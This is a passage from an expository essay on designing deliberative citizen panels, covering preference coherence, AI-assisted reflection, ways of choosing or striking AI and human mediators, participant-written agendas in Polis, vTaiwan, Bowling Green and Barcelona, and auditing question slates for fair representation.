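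List sets out the mechanism in three steps. People first agree on a dimension, such as how soon the town will see results. They then agree where each option belongs on it. Buses might start next month, road repairs might take a summer and cycle lanes two years. Finally, each person finds a favourite point on that dimension and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

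Preferences that fit this pattern are single-peaked. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, there is no cycle, and the median person's favourite beats or ties every other option. In the opening example, A's and B's preferences fit the line from buses through repairs to cycle lanes, but C's do not, because C most prefers cycle lanes, at one end, and ranks buses, at the other end, above repairs.

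Twenty residents on the panel share C's ranking. If 11 of them moved repairs up to second place, repairs would beat buses by 31 votes to 29 and cycle lanes by 40 to 20. The voting cycle would disappear even though nobody had changed their first choice.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants and measured the share it fitted. The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points after deliberation.

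Agreement on the top choice rose on only four of the 13 issues, so participants did not simply converge on the same favourite. The share of participants who fitted the line rose by 15 percentage points among those who finished with more factual knowledge and by 5 points among those who finished with less. This suggests that learning played a part and that people were not just copying political leaders.

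The share rose by about 13 points on the ten issues of low or moderate prominence, but it did not rise on average on the three prominent ones, which were the British monarchy, the Australian republic and the airport in New Haven. List and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people have already discussed prominent issues in everyday life, so their preferences should already be close to single-peaked.

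The starting figures give this explanation only weak support. Before deliberating, about 75% of participants fitted a common line on the prominent issues, compared with 49% on the least prominent. But the prominent issues had three options each, and with three options at least two-thirds of people will always fit some line if nobody ranks two options equally. The least prominent issues had four options, for which the minimum is one-third. Both sets of issues therefore started only about a quarter of the way from the minimum to a perfect fit. A town that has argued for years about closing its high street to cars should not assume that the argument has aligned people's preferences, or that another weekend of arguing will.

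Moderators in these polls intervened as little as they could and did not push people towards or away from any option, and participants' preferences still became more coherent. But the organisers had already written the options and supplied balanced briefings. The polls therefore support minimal moderation once a list of options exists, but they do not show whether a group could do without a list.

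Discussion may also fail to make group preferences coherent. In computer simulations for *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021), deliberation among people strongly biased towards their own opinions tended to create incoherent group preferences. Critics also point out that the options on many issues cannot be arranged along a single line. List replies that weaker conditions can prevent cycles too. For example, it is enough that every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last.

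List cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in practice, even without deliberation. This is more reassuring for choosing among three projects than for dividing a budget, where McKelvey's theorem applies.

A mediator could also steer the group by suggesting the shared dimension. If enough people accept a line that runs from buses through repairs to cycle lanes, repairs win because they are in the middle. If the line had buses in the middle, buses would win once 11 of the residents who share B's ranking moved buses up to second place. A summary reporting that "the panel is divided over how soon it wants results" favours road repairs, though it may sound neutral. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) argue that people should examine both the content of such a shared understanding and how it came about. It would be safer for the mediator to ask residents what they think the choice is about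 and report all the answers.

### Private reflection before the discussion

An AI system can also help a group without managing its agenda. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, who discussed a public policy by text in 391 groups of three. The policies included work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking privately to an LLM, which took no part in the discussion itself. Its instructions were to stay neutral and help them work out what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

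An LLM also scored the discussions on a scale covering how well people justified their positions, how they treated counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups that had reflected with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median control group. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The gains were concentrated in groups with people on both sides of the issue.

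Li and colleagues also checked whether the AI steered people's opinions. After the private reflection, 30% of people in the AI condition had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% in the control condition. But by the end of the discussion, ratings had moved by about the same amount in every condition, and the direction of movement did not differ. The AI seems to have affected when people reconsidered more than their final ratings, although these results do not rule out a small shift in those ratings.

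Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have rewarded the style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers report that its scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. Opinions within groups also moved closer together during discussion, most in the AI condition, but the reported tests show only that the change in each condition differs from zero, not that the conditions differ from each other.

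No group had to choose among several options, so the experiment cannot show whether private reflection makes majority cycles less likely. It does show that an AI can improve a discussion without choosing the issues, ordering the votes or drafting the options. On the transport panel, all 60 residents could reflect at the same time, which would add only seven minutes to the session. The organisers would need to read some of the transcripts, with the residents' permission, because nobody else at the table would see a leading question in a private chat.

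## Letting participants choose, strike or veto the mediator

A mediator that only enforces a fixed list of issues still phrases questions and writes summaries, so it matters which mediator the panel gets. If the council chooses it, residents who distrust the council have reason to distrust the mediator too. Residents could choose instead, but those who disagree about the budget may also disagree about the mediator, so they need a method that selects one even if they never agree.

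People in legal disputes have the same problem when they choose an arbitrator, a private third party who hears both sides and usually makes a binding decision. An arbitrator has more power than an AI mediator, which leaves the vote to the group, but the methods for choosing an arbitrator could also work for choosing a mediator.

### How the two sides choose an arbitrator

The sides usually start with a list of names from an organisation that neither controls. A strike lets a side remove a name from the list without giving a reason.

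With alternating strikes, the two sides take turns removing one name from an odd-numbered list, and the last person left gets the job. With strike-and-rank, also called veto-rank, both sides act separately and at the same time. If the list has five names, each side strikes two and ranks the other three. Among the people neither side struck, the one with the best combined rank gets the job, and a random draw breaks ties. With shortlisting, one side picks three of the five names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three.

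The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, normally uses a looser form of strike-and-rank. According to its *AAA Arbitrator Listing, Appointment and Review*, each side may strike any names it likes and rank the rest, and the AAA invites the highest-ranked person to serve. The two sides may therefore strike every name between them. The AAA's form for a service that only supplies lists sets a minimum search fee of $750, which the AAA keeps even if no name is left.

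### Whether people strike honestly

Strike-and-rank works well if both sides strike the names they like least and rank the others honestly. Each side then gets someone it likes at least as much as its middle choice, and no other name on the list would suit both sides better. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) shows why the two sides may not stay honest.

Suppose one side ranks five candidates P, Q, R, S, T and the other ranks them Q, P, R, S, T. If both are honest, they each strike S and T, and a draw decides between P and Q. The first side can ensure that P wins by striking Q instead of S. But if the second side does the same by striking P, R wins, even though both sides preferred P and Q to R.

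De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which both sides act at once can rule out such results when the sides know each other's preferences and act strategically. Shortlisting can rule them out in two steps. The first side shortlists its own favourite among the other side's top three, along with the other side's two least favourite names. In the example, it would shortlist P, S and T, and the second side would pick P. Going first is an advantage here, so a coin toss should decide who does.

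The researchers tested both procedures on 158 students at New York University. In each of 40 rounds, with changing partners, pairs of students chose among five options worth between nothing and $1 to each of them. In this table, a result is poor if it gave either student less than their middle choice, or if another option would have been better for both.

| How the pair's rankings compared | Students who were honest under strike-and-rank | Poor results, strike-and-rank | Poor results, shortlisting |
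|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with no shared pattern | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every row, though the difference in the third row is not statistically significant. Strike-and-rank improved with practice. Among students with completely opposed rankings, it missed the middle option 41% of the time in the first ten rounds but 11% in the last ten, slightly less often than shortlisting (13%). Residents will choose a mediator once, so the early figures are more relevant to them.

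The third row shows how shortlisting can go wrong. Some students left the shared second choice off the shortlist and offered their own favourite with two options that both sides disliked. Some of their partners then picked one of the disliked options, losing money to punish them. Neighbours who have argued about cycle lanes for years might do the same.

Evidence from real disputes is less clear. Bloom and Cavanagh (1986), in *An Analysis of the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied contract disputes between New Jersey's local governments and their police and fire unions. A state commission sent both sides the same seven names and asked each to strike three and rank the other four. In the 75 cases where both sides fully followed the instructions, an average of 2.47 names remained after the strikes. One name would have remained if the sides' preferences had been completely opposed, four if they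 had been identical, and about 2.3 on average if both sides had struck names at random. Both sides ranked the same name first in 21 of these cases.

Both sides preferred experienced arbitrators, and each preferred people who seemed to have favoured its side before. Bloom and Cavanagh found no sign of strategic ranking. Their main check compared the preferences implied by complete rankings with those implied by first choices alone, assuming that even a strategic side ranks its true favourite first. De Clippel and colleagues object that a side has no reason to rank its favourite first if it expects the other side to strike that person. In later New Jersey records, they found 249 occasions when an employer saw the same two arbitrators on two lists, with no new experience of either in between. The employer reversed its ranking of the two about a third of the time.

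This suggests strategy but does not prove it, because an employer who hardly cared which of the two arbitrators it got might also rank them differently each time. Bloom and Cavanagh thought the parties were fairly indifferent between many of the arbitrators.

Residents who have just met may have less reason to misrepresent their preferences among mediators. In an unpublished paper that de Clippel and colleagues describe, Bloom and Cavanagh showed that when each side thinks the other is equally likely to have any ranking of the mediators, neither side gains by being dishonest if the other is honest. Strike-and-rank may therefore suit a new panel better than the laboratory results suggest, if the residents choose the mediator before they learn each other's views.

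### Striking AI mediators

Each candidate AI mediator should be a specific combination of model, prompt and settings. The settings include the model's randomness and, in a system like the Habermas Machine, the voting rule. The same model with a different prompt should count as a separate candidate, because different prompts for Gemini produced shifts of different sizes in the charity experiment.

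Suppose 30 of the panel's residents want more spent on buses and 30 want more spent on road repairs, and the council offers five candidate mediators, P to T. P is prompted to start with people who have no car, and T with journey times. Q leans the same way as P, and S the same way as T, but less strongly. R opens by asking what the budget should achieve. The bus bloc ranks them P, Q, R, S, T, and the repairs bloc ranks them in the opposite order. Each bloc can strike two candidates, so the bus bloc removes S and T, the repairs bloc removes P and Q, and R is left.

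More blocs require a longer list. If b blocs have s strikes each, they can remove at most bs candidates, so a list of bs + 1 guarantees that at least one remains. Three blocs with two strikes each therefore need seven candidates. If some of their strikes overlap, more than one candidate remains, and the blocs' rankings can be used to choose among them.

The protection for each bloc also gets weaker, because each bloc can strike a smaller share of the list.

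| Blocs | Strikes each | Candidates needed | Lowest a bloc could rank the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3rd of 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 5th of 7 |
| 6 (one per table) | 1 | 7 | 6th of 7 |
| 60 (every resident) | 1 | 61 | 60th of 61 |

Simultaneous strikes can also leave a candidate that nobody wants as the only survivor. Suppose one of seven candidates is obviously broken, and its summaries leave out half the comments. Each of three blocs might expect another to strike it, and use its own strikes on candidates that favour its opponents. If the blocs strike six different candidates between them, only the broken one is left. Taking turns in public prevents this, because the last bloc to strike sees the broken candidate next to one that works and can strike the broken one.

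It is not obvious how shortlisting would work with three blocs, since the theory and the experiment both involved two sides. If the panel divides into two blocs, shortlisting is simple enough for residents to learn in a few minutes.

### What residents need to know first

Arbitrators have track records that people can look up. The New Jersey commission sent out their résumés, and the unions and employers could read their past decisions. A new version of an AI mediator has no such record, so the organisers have to create one.

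They could give every candidate the same 60 comments on a practice question, such as the opening hours of the town library, and ask each for an opening question, three options and a one-page summary. Residents would see the results and the prompts, but not the names of the models or suppliers. Each candidate should do the exercise several times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt.

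Organisers have to compromise when they choose the practice question. A mediator that summarises views about the library fairly might still slant a discussion of buses. But if the practice question is the budget itself, residents will strike the mediators they expect to favour the other side, much as the unions and employers did. Strikes from opposed blocs partly cancel each other out, as long as the blocs are equally well informed.

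In arbitration, the two sides often don't know equally much about the candidates. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* reports that the average firm in its data on securities disputes had been through 81 cases, and that brokerage firms often keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. A customer with one complaint has neither that experience nor such a list. On the transport panel, a bus company or cycling group could test the candidates privately and tell its supporters which to remove. The organisers can reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same samples and announcing the candidates only on the day.

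Residents can spot a patronising tone or a missing minority view in samples of the mediator's output, but not a small shift in where the money goes, so they also need the supplier's test results.

### Who defines the blocs and who writes the list

Someone has to decide which residents form a bloc, and that decision affects who gets the strikes. Suppose 20 residents put buses first, 20 put cycle lanes first and 20 put road repairs first. If each group forms its own bloc, it gets two strikes. If the organisers instead treat everyone who doesn't put buses first as a single bloc, those 40 residents share two strikes while the 20 bus supporters keep two. Giving the strikes to the six tables avoids this, but a view that a third of the panel holds could then be in the minority at every table and never control a strike.

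Residents could form the blocs themselves. Each resident may sign one petition to remove a candidate, and a petition with ten signatures removes that candidate. Sixty residents can complete at most six petitions, so if there are seven candidates, at least one will remain. Any ten residents with the same objection can act on it without anyone having to classify them. However, this favours people who are good at collecting signatures, and ten shy residents spread across six tables may never learn that they share an objection.

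Whoever writes the list of candidates has more power than any bloc, because strikes protect residents only against faults that differ between candidates. If every candidate favours buses to some extent, the strikes will probably leave one that favours them moderately. If every candidate repeats the first figure somebody mentions, as the mediators in the charity experiment may have done, no combination of strikes will remove the problem.

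A larger pool helps with the first problem. The New Jersey commission drew its lists from a screened roster of about 70 people. In 1998, the US securities industry's regulator announced that software would generate its lists and combine the two sides' rankings, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 98-90*. A group of councils could keep a similar roster of AI mediators from several suppliers and draw seven at random for each panel. This would not protect against a fault that all the mediators share, so the councils should test candidates for steering before adding them to the roster. They could also include a human facilitator on every list.

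### Delay, time and comparability

If last year's budget continues until the panel adopts a new one, residents who like that budget may gain from having no mediator, which gives them a reason to keep objecting to mediators. A fixed number of strikes and a deadline for using them prevent this, because a bloc that misses the deadline loses its strikes and the process continues.

Objections during the process are harder to limit. In the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator service, an AI drafts the decision and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AI also selects the human arbitrator. If either side objects to that person on grounds such as bias, the association removes them and the AI selects another. The rules don't limit the number of objections, although the association may drop a case if one side breaks its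 standards of conduct.

A panel should be able to replace a mediator that performs badly, but a bloc could use the same right to undo a vote it has just lost. The organisers could allow one replacement, only between issues, and let earlier votes stand. They could keep the second-placed candidate ready to take over.

Even without delays, choosing a mediator would take 48 minutes, or 48 hours of residents' time across the panel. That includes 21 minutes to read samples from seven candidates at three minutes each, 15 minutes for discussion, and 12 minutes for six strikes at two minutes each. Having seven candidates also makes testing more expensive. Comparing each of them with having no mediator takes 1,680 groups, at the 210 groups per condition estimated earlier, instead of the 420 needed for one candidate. At the rates in the charity experiment, participant payments would rise from about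 $17,000 to $67,000. Councils that used the same roster could share that cost.

All six tables should use the same mediator. If each table chose its own, nobody could tell whether one table gave more to cycle lanes because of its residents or because of its mediator.

### The right to refuse an AI mediator

Residents who strike a candidate get a different AI, which doesn't help someone who wants no AI at all. The American Arbitration Association requires both sides to agree to use its AI Arbitrator, and the side that receives a claim has ten business days to agree. If that side refuses and the two had already agreed to the association's arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary process. The side that filed the claim gets its $2,500 filing cost back.

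*International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin Gump, describes consent as one of the main pillars of arbitration. Requiring consent also limits how many people use the AI Arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued an award by March 2026, four months after its launch, partly because both sides had to agree to use it. The association has since extended the service to commercial disputes.

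Unanimous agreement would be much harder to reach on a panel. If each of the 60 residents independently had a 98% chance of accepting an AI mediator, the chance that all would accept is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. One person could also decide how the other 59 deliberate by refusing. It would be more practical to give each resident the right to sit at a table with a human facilitator while the other tables use the AI.

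Residents on a panel discussing their town's transport budget have a good claim to the right to choose a human mediator. Someone who dislikes a company's AI can often go elsewhere, but the town has only one transport budget, and residents who leave the panel lose their say in it. Offering a table with a human mediator might also keep people who distrust AI on the panel, which would make it more representative, and it would help residents whose English the AI tends to misread.

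But a human mediator is not necessarily fairer, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments saw more bias in the human mediators' statements than in the machine's. Gathering the objectors at one table also means that the other five tables don't hear their views. The results from the table with the human mediator would be hard to compare with the rest, because its members chose to be there.

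The right also can't protect anyone from the AI's influence on the final budget. If the AI merges the six tables' statements, it also decides how much of the human table's statement to keep. To avoid that, a person would have to merge the statements for the whole panel, including the residents who were happy with the AI. The objectors should at least be able to check how the merged text represents their table's statement.

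A company that refuses the AI also bears the cost itself. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page reports savings of 35% or more in early construction cases, which the company would give up. When a resident refuses, the council, not the resident, pays for the facilitator, so the council needs to set a deadline for refusals before it books staff.

Some people may refuse an AI mediator because it is unfamiliar. In a survey for the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more than those who did not. Experience may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Either way, residents can make a better decision after trying the mediator on the practice question. The association offers its users a similar trial through a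 simulator that produces a non-binding result from one side's documents.

Consent to an AI mediator also has to be active and informed. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* describe a fault that made new AI Arbitrator cases default to a binding award, which the association fixed by making users select the type of award. A panel's sign-up form should likewise leave the box for the AI unticked. It should also explain which steps residents will never see. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator, for example, can correct its summaries of their case but don't see its analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

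A resident who asks for a human should also know how much that person will rely on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports on a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would notice such reliance when the text contains no obvious errors. If a facilitator pastes participants' comments into a chatbot and reads out the summary, the resident still has an AI mediator, so the council should decide beforehand which tools its facilitators may use.

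## Giving participants control of the issue list

Whichever mediator the panel chooses, someone has to write the issue list it will enforce. The council could write it, or the mediator's software could compile it from residents' comments, but either would then determine whether school crossings are discussed. Residents could instead write the list themselves. Several governments have let the public do something similar, although in each case officials, volunteers or software still determined what happened to some of the suggestions.

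### Submitting and voting on statements

Polis is open-source software for collecting opinions from large groups. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. An organiser posts a question, and participants answer it with short statements. Other participants see these one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Using only the votes, the software groups people who vote alike, and finds the statements that divide the groups and those that all of them support. Its developers want to shift control of the agenda from organisers to participants.

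Organisers still keep a good deal of control. *Prompt*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, explains that the organisers' question sets the frame and scope of the answers. Organisers also write seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), these statements help set the tone, and more active facilitators later add their own to clarify ideas they see emerging. By default, nobody sees a participant's statement until the organiser approves it.

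The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* advises organisers to reject nonsense, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. If they have accepted "We need better traffic management", for example, they should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". But a resident could agree with the second statement and still want the money to go to buses, so the two might get different votes. When organisers reject a statement with two ideas, they are advised to split it and submit the halves as seed statements, which makes the organisers their authors. Participants are not told whether their statement was accepted, although the project encourages organisers to publish the full data afterwards, including the rejected statements.

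The software also uses a formula to show statements more often if they are new, if they help to tell the groups apart or if many people agree with them. Other things being equal, a statement with 20% agreement appears about a sixteenth as often as one with 80%.

In 2015, a Taiwanese participation project called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only 100 of them wrote statements. Moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98. Participants could decide what to say about Uber, but they did not choose it as the topic. Government departments had asked vTaiwan to take it up, and vTaiwan's facilitators helped to define the topic, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation*.

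Letting participants write their own statements still made a difference. People in the group that opposed Uber tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions. A moderator who treated the two statements about taxis as duplicates could also have erased the distinction between them.

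vTaiwan now runs on volunteers, without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. For a discussion in November 2024, its members chose the topic by vote. They picked the question of whether central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking. The organisers still supplied many of the statements. vTaiwan (2024) reports 56 participants and 54 statements, of which participants had added thirty-odd, so the organisers must have written at least 15.

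Even without moderation, a few people would write most of the agenda. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* puts the usual ratio at about ten voters for every person who submits a statement. At that ratio, about six of the transport panel's 60 residents would write the issue list. The organisers can avoid this by asking every resident to write one question before anyone votes.

### Bowling Green's 4,000 ideas

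A much larger case comes from Bowling Green, a city in Warren County, Kentucky. In early 2025, the county asked residents what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. It worked with Innovation Engine, a local strategy firm, the Computational Democracy Project, and Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google. The official report, *We Asked. You answered*, says 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes over 33 days, or about 131 each. The average participant saw only about 3% of the roughly 4,000 ideas, but the average idea still received about 260 votes.

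Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by 7 March. Moderators had already removed more than a third of them, mainly for redundancy, leaving nearly 3,500. Reading 5,500 statements once, at 30 seconds each, takes about 46 hours, so moderators in a process this size will be tempted to let an LLM find the duplicates.

The organisers stopped accepting ideas on 10 March and kept the last week for voting. About 4,700 people had taken part by 7 March, so some 40% of the eventual participants had three days or less to add anything. Later statements tend to repeat earlier ones, so the cut-off had a practical reason, but it left latecomers mostly reacting to an agenda that other people had written.

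AI did its main work after the vote, when Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and drafted summaries. Splitting an issue across topics can make it look smaller than it is. The report lists 21 ideas about homelessness under housing and another 59 about homelessness and social services under public safety. A planner who read only the housing chapter would see about a quarter of these ideas.

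Local leaders then decided what to do with the ideas. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), eight volunteer groups, which had started meeting before the public consultation, combined the residents' ideas with their own. Innovation Engine and a steering committee reduced the groups' recommendations to nine priority initiatives. The plan's summary of the nine includes developing the riverfront, which was popular with residents. It does not list easing traffic by name, though the initiative on land use and infrastructure may cover it. Residents had submitted 209 ideas about roads and traffic, and measures to fix the busy Scottsville Road had drawn wide agreement. Nothing obliged the leaders to adopt the residents' most popular ideas.

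### Proposing and endorsing projects

Decidim, an open-source participation platform, gives residents more say over the final choice. Starting in 2020, Barcelona used it to let residents allocate €30 million of the city budget. Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026) gives the figures for each stage.

| Stage | Proposals left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Residents submit proposals | 1,982 | Residents |
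| Legal, technical and financial checks | 823 | City staff |
| Each participant supports 2 to 10 proposals | 204 | Residents |
| Final vote within each district's budget | 76 | Residents |

City staff removed more proposals (1,159) than the two rounds of voting did (747). However, they had to publish a reason for every rejection, so anyone whose proposal was rejected could see why and dispute the decision. This is a simple improvement on Polis, where authors hear nothing. Publishing reasons would also work for an AI mediator that screens suggestions, provided a person reads them.

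Other choices are less visible. Decidim's guide for administrators, *Proposals*, shows that they set how many votes each person has, the order in which proposals appear and whether participants can see the running totals. They can also add official proposals, so a city that wanted a tram could propose one and sort the list so that it came first.

Choosing the proposals with the most support also favours large and organised groups. Suppose each of the 60 panel members may support six questions. If 31 members support the same six questions about buses and the other 29 support six about roads and cycle lanes, the bus questions take every slot. Barcelona City Council's *Nearly 30,000 people take part in the prioritisation stage* describes how many organisations promoted their favourite projects on social media, on posters and through messaging apps in the second round of the city's participatory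 budgets. The city did protect children, who could easily have lost out, by letting those aged 8 to 13 in each district choose two of the 25 projects that went to the final vote. Three of the children's projects eventually won funding.

### A standing council that chooses the topic

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, gives the choice of topic to a separate body. In 2019, its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lottery to serve for 18 months. The council picks topics for citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 other residents. Any 100 residents can suggest a topic, as can the government and the political groups in parliament.

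The council chooses a topic before the lottery for the assembly, so council members cannot know which side of an argument will have more seats. They also have time to look into the suggestions, whereas a weekend panel might have an hour. But the assembly members, who spend their weekends on the topic, have no say in choosing it. The council also relies on a permanent secretariat, which can influence the choice through the information it prepares.

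A town could copy this cheaply by asking a dozen members of last year's panel to choose this year's issues. This would suit a dispute where residents are likely to fight over the agenda. If the council also wants this year's 60 residents to feel that the list is theirs, it could let the dozen choose some of the issues and leave the rest to the residents.

### Auditing a short list

If each of the 60 residents writes a question and the panel has time for six, someone has to choose a slate, a small set of items that stands for many contributions. Justified representation, a minimum standard for slates, requires that when k items are chosen for n people, any group of at least n/k people who share a view has at least one item that represents it. With six slots for 60 residents, any ten who share a concern are therefore entitled to one of the slots.

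De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, turn this standard into an audit. The auditor takes each omitted question in turn and counts the people it would serve better than anything on the slate. If the largest such group has c members, the slate's score is

score = c × k / n

and the slate passes if the score is below 1. Suppose 14 residents prefer an omitted question about school crossings to everything on the slate. The score is 14 × 6/60 = 1.4, so the slate fails. With eight such residents it is 0.8, and the slate passes. A group of exactly ten gives a score of 1, which also fails, because ten people are enough to claim a slot. The slate with six bus questions scores 2.9 if all 29 other residents wanted the same question about road repairs.

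The count is more complicated when people rate the questions instead of approving or rejecting them. Everyone in the group must then rate the omitted question above the same cut-off and rate nothing on the slate above it. Suppose seven residents give the crossings question 9 out of 10 and their favourite listed question 6, while seven others give them 5 and 3. All 14 prefer the crossings question, but no single cut-off works for both sets of seven. The audit therefore counts only seven people, and the slate passes with 0.7. Organisers could instead count everyone who prefers the omitted question, but then majority cycles can mean that no slate passes. Asking residents to approve or reject each question avoids both problems, although it records less about how much they care.

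For 60 residents with one question each, the most basic version of the audit makes 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in under a second. De and colleagues also provide a faster method for large groups.

Passing the audit guarantees very little to large groups. If 40 residents care most about buses, a slate with one bus question and five on other subjects can still pass, because the standard requires only that they get something. Stronger standards exist, but De and colleagues leave auditing them to future work.

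### How moderators and GPT-4o scored

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 sessions from three deliberative polls, one on American electoral reform and two on AI. Each session had between 48 and 293 participants, who discussed the topic in small groups and proposed questions for a panel of experts. A moderator chose which questions to ask. The researchers compared the moderators' selections with three alternatives. The first was a random selection. The second came from an integer program, an optimisation method that searched the participants' questions for the set with the lowest score. For the third, GPT-4o read all the questions and wrote new ones to represent them, repeating this 100 times per session.

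| How the slate was made | Average score over 12 sessions | Lowest and highest | Sessions scoring 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection (average of 100) | 1.25 | 1.08–1.46 | 12 |
| Moderator | 1.10 | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100) | 0.82 | 0.55–1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.44 | 0.28–0.58 | 0 |
| Integer program | 0.37 | 0.24–0.53 | 0 |

The moderators' slates failed in six of the 12 sessions, and in three they scored worse than the average random selection. The worst slate had 11 questions for 293 people and scored 2.23. By the audit's measure, about 60 people shared a concern that the slate did not cover.

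These figures probably make the moderators look worse than they were. The researchers chose the integer program's slate and the best GPT-4o slate for their low scores, while the moderators may also have wanted questions that the experts could answer well. In the two sessions with the highest scores, moderators had asked the experts several similar questions together. The audit counted only one question from each such set at a time and averaged the results, so the moderators got no credit for asking the others.

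De and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o's slates consistently did better than the existing human process is true of the best of 100 slates, but not of the average one. The average slate scored worse than the moderator's in two sessions, and in three sessions its score was above 1. An organiser who generates only one list should expect a roughly average result, so most of the benefit comes from generating many lists and auditing them all.

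Choosing among the lists that pass also involves discretion. If 80 of 100 draft lists pass, a mediator or an official could pick the one with the least about cycle lanes and truthfully report that it passed the audit. The organisers can prevent this by committing beforehand to use the list with the lowest score and to draw lots if there is a tie.

### Using similar text as a stand-in for preferences

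De and colleagues had no record of what participants thought of each other's questions, so they estimated it from the wording. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The researchers assumed that people value a question more when its embedding is closer to that of their own question.

The researchers tested the models on pairs of Quora questions that people had marked as having the same or different meanings. Given one pair of each kind, the models rated the matching pair as more similar about 87% of the time. Slates that the integer program had chosen using one model also passed when the researchers scored them with two others. These checks show that the method can recognise similar questions fairly well, but not that participants would have been happy with the questions it chose for them.

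People who want opposite things can ask similarly worded questions, such as "Should the town raise parking charges?" and "Should the town cut parking charges?" Treating one as a substitute for the other does little harm when the slate is a list of questions for experts, because an answer about parking charges may help both people. But if the slate is a list of options for a vote, the substitution could remove a whole side of the argument.

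The method also assumes that the question a person wrote is the one they care about most. A resident who cares most about crossings might ask about bus fares because someone else at the table had already asked about crossings. If 14 residents did this, the audit would find no group that wanted crossings, and a slate that left crossings out would pass.

A panel of 60 can avoid these problems by asking people directly. Each resident could read 60 questions and mark the ones they would like to discuss in about ten minutes, at ten seconds per question. With five more minutes for each resident to write their own, the whole panel would spend 15 hours. The audit can then use the marks and needs no language model. Bowling Green could not have done this, because nobody would read 4,000 ideas. A very large process has to estimate most preferences from text or from a small share of the possible votes.

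### Selecting questions or writing new ones

A slate can consist of participants' own questions or of new ones that merge several of them. In the 12 sessions, the integer program's selection of participants' questions beat the best GPT-4o slate on representation six times, tied with it three times and lost three times. It won in the four largest sessions, although finding the best selection in sessions that large could take too long for live use. Letting a model rewrite people's questions therefore does little to improve representation.

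Merged questions read better. In the first session on electoral reform, the integer program's slate included three loosely worded questions about ranked-choice voting, one of which asked for two pros and two cons. GPT-4o's slate also scored 0.42 but sounded like a professional interviewer's list. A polished list could save an expert panel time and spare people embarrassment about their spelling.

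But a mediator that rewrites questions can also change their frame. One participant in that session had asked whether proportional representation would help with gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. GPT-4o's slate included a question about how proportional representation would "mitigate political polarization", which assumes that it would. On the transport panel, "Would cycle lanes reduce traffic?" could similarly become "How would cycle lanes reduce traffic?", and the two would be nearly identical by text similarity.

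Rewriting can also get the meaning wrong. vTaiwan's volunteers tried using AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' opinions about a law against fraud. People Powered reports that the AI replaced a Mandarin word that can mean either a driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters with a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters". Local participants found this confusing.

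For a list of six, the safer default is to use residents' own wording and correct only the spelling. If several residents ask almost the same thing, the panel can use one version and print the others underneath. De and colleagues' software helps by showing moderators which submitted questions are closest to each generated one. A merged question should go on the list only if the residents whose questions it replaces approve it.

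### Duplicates, campaigns and missing issues

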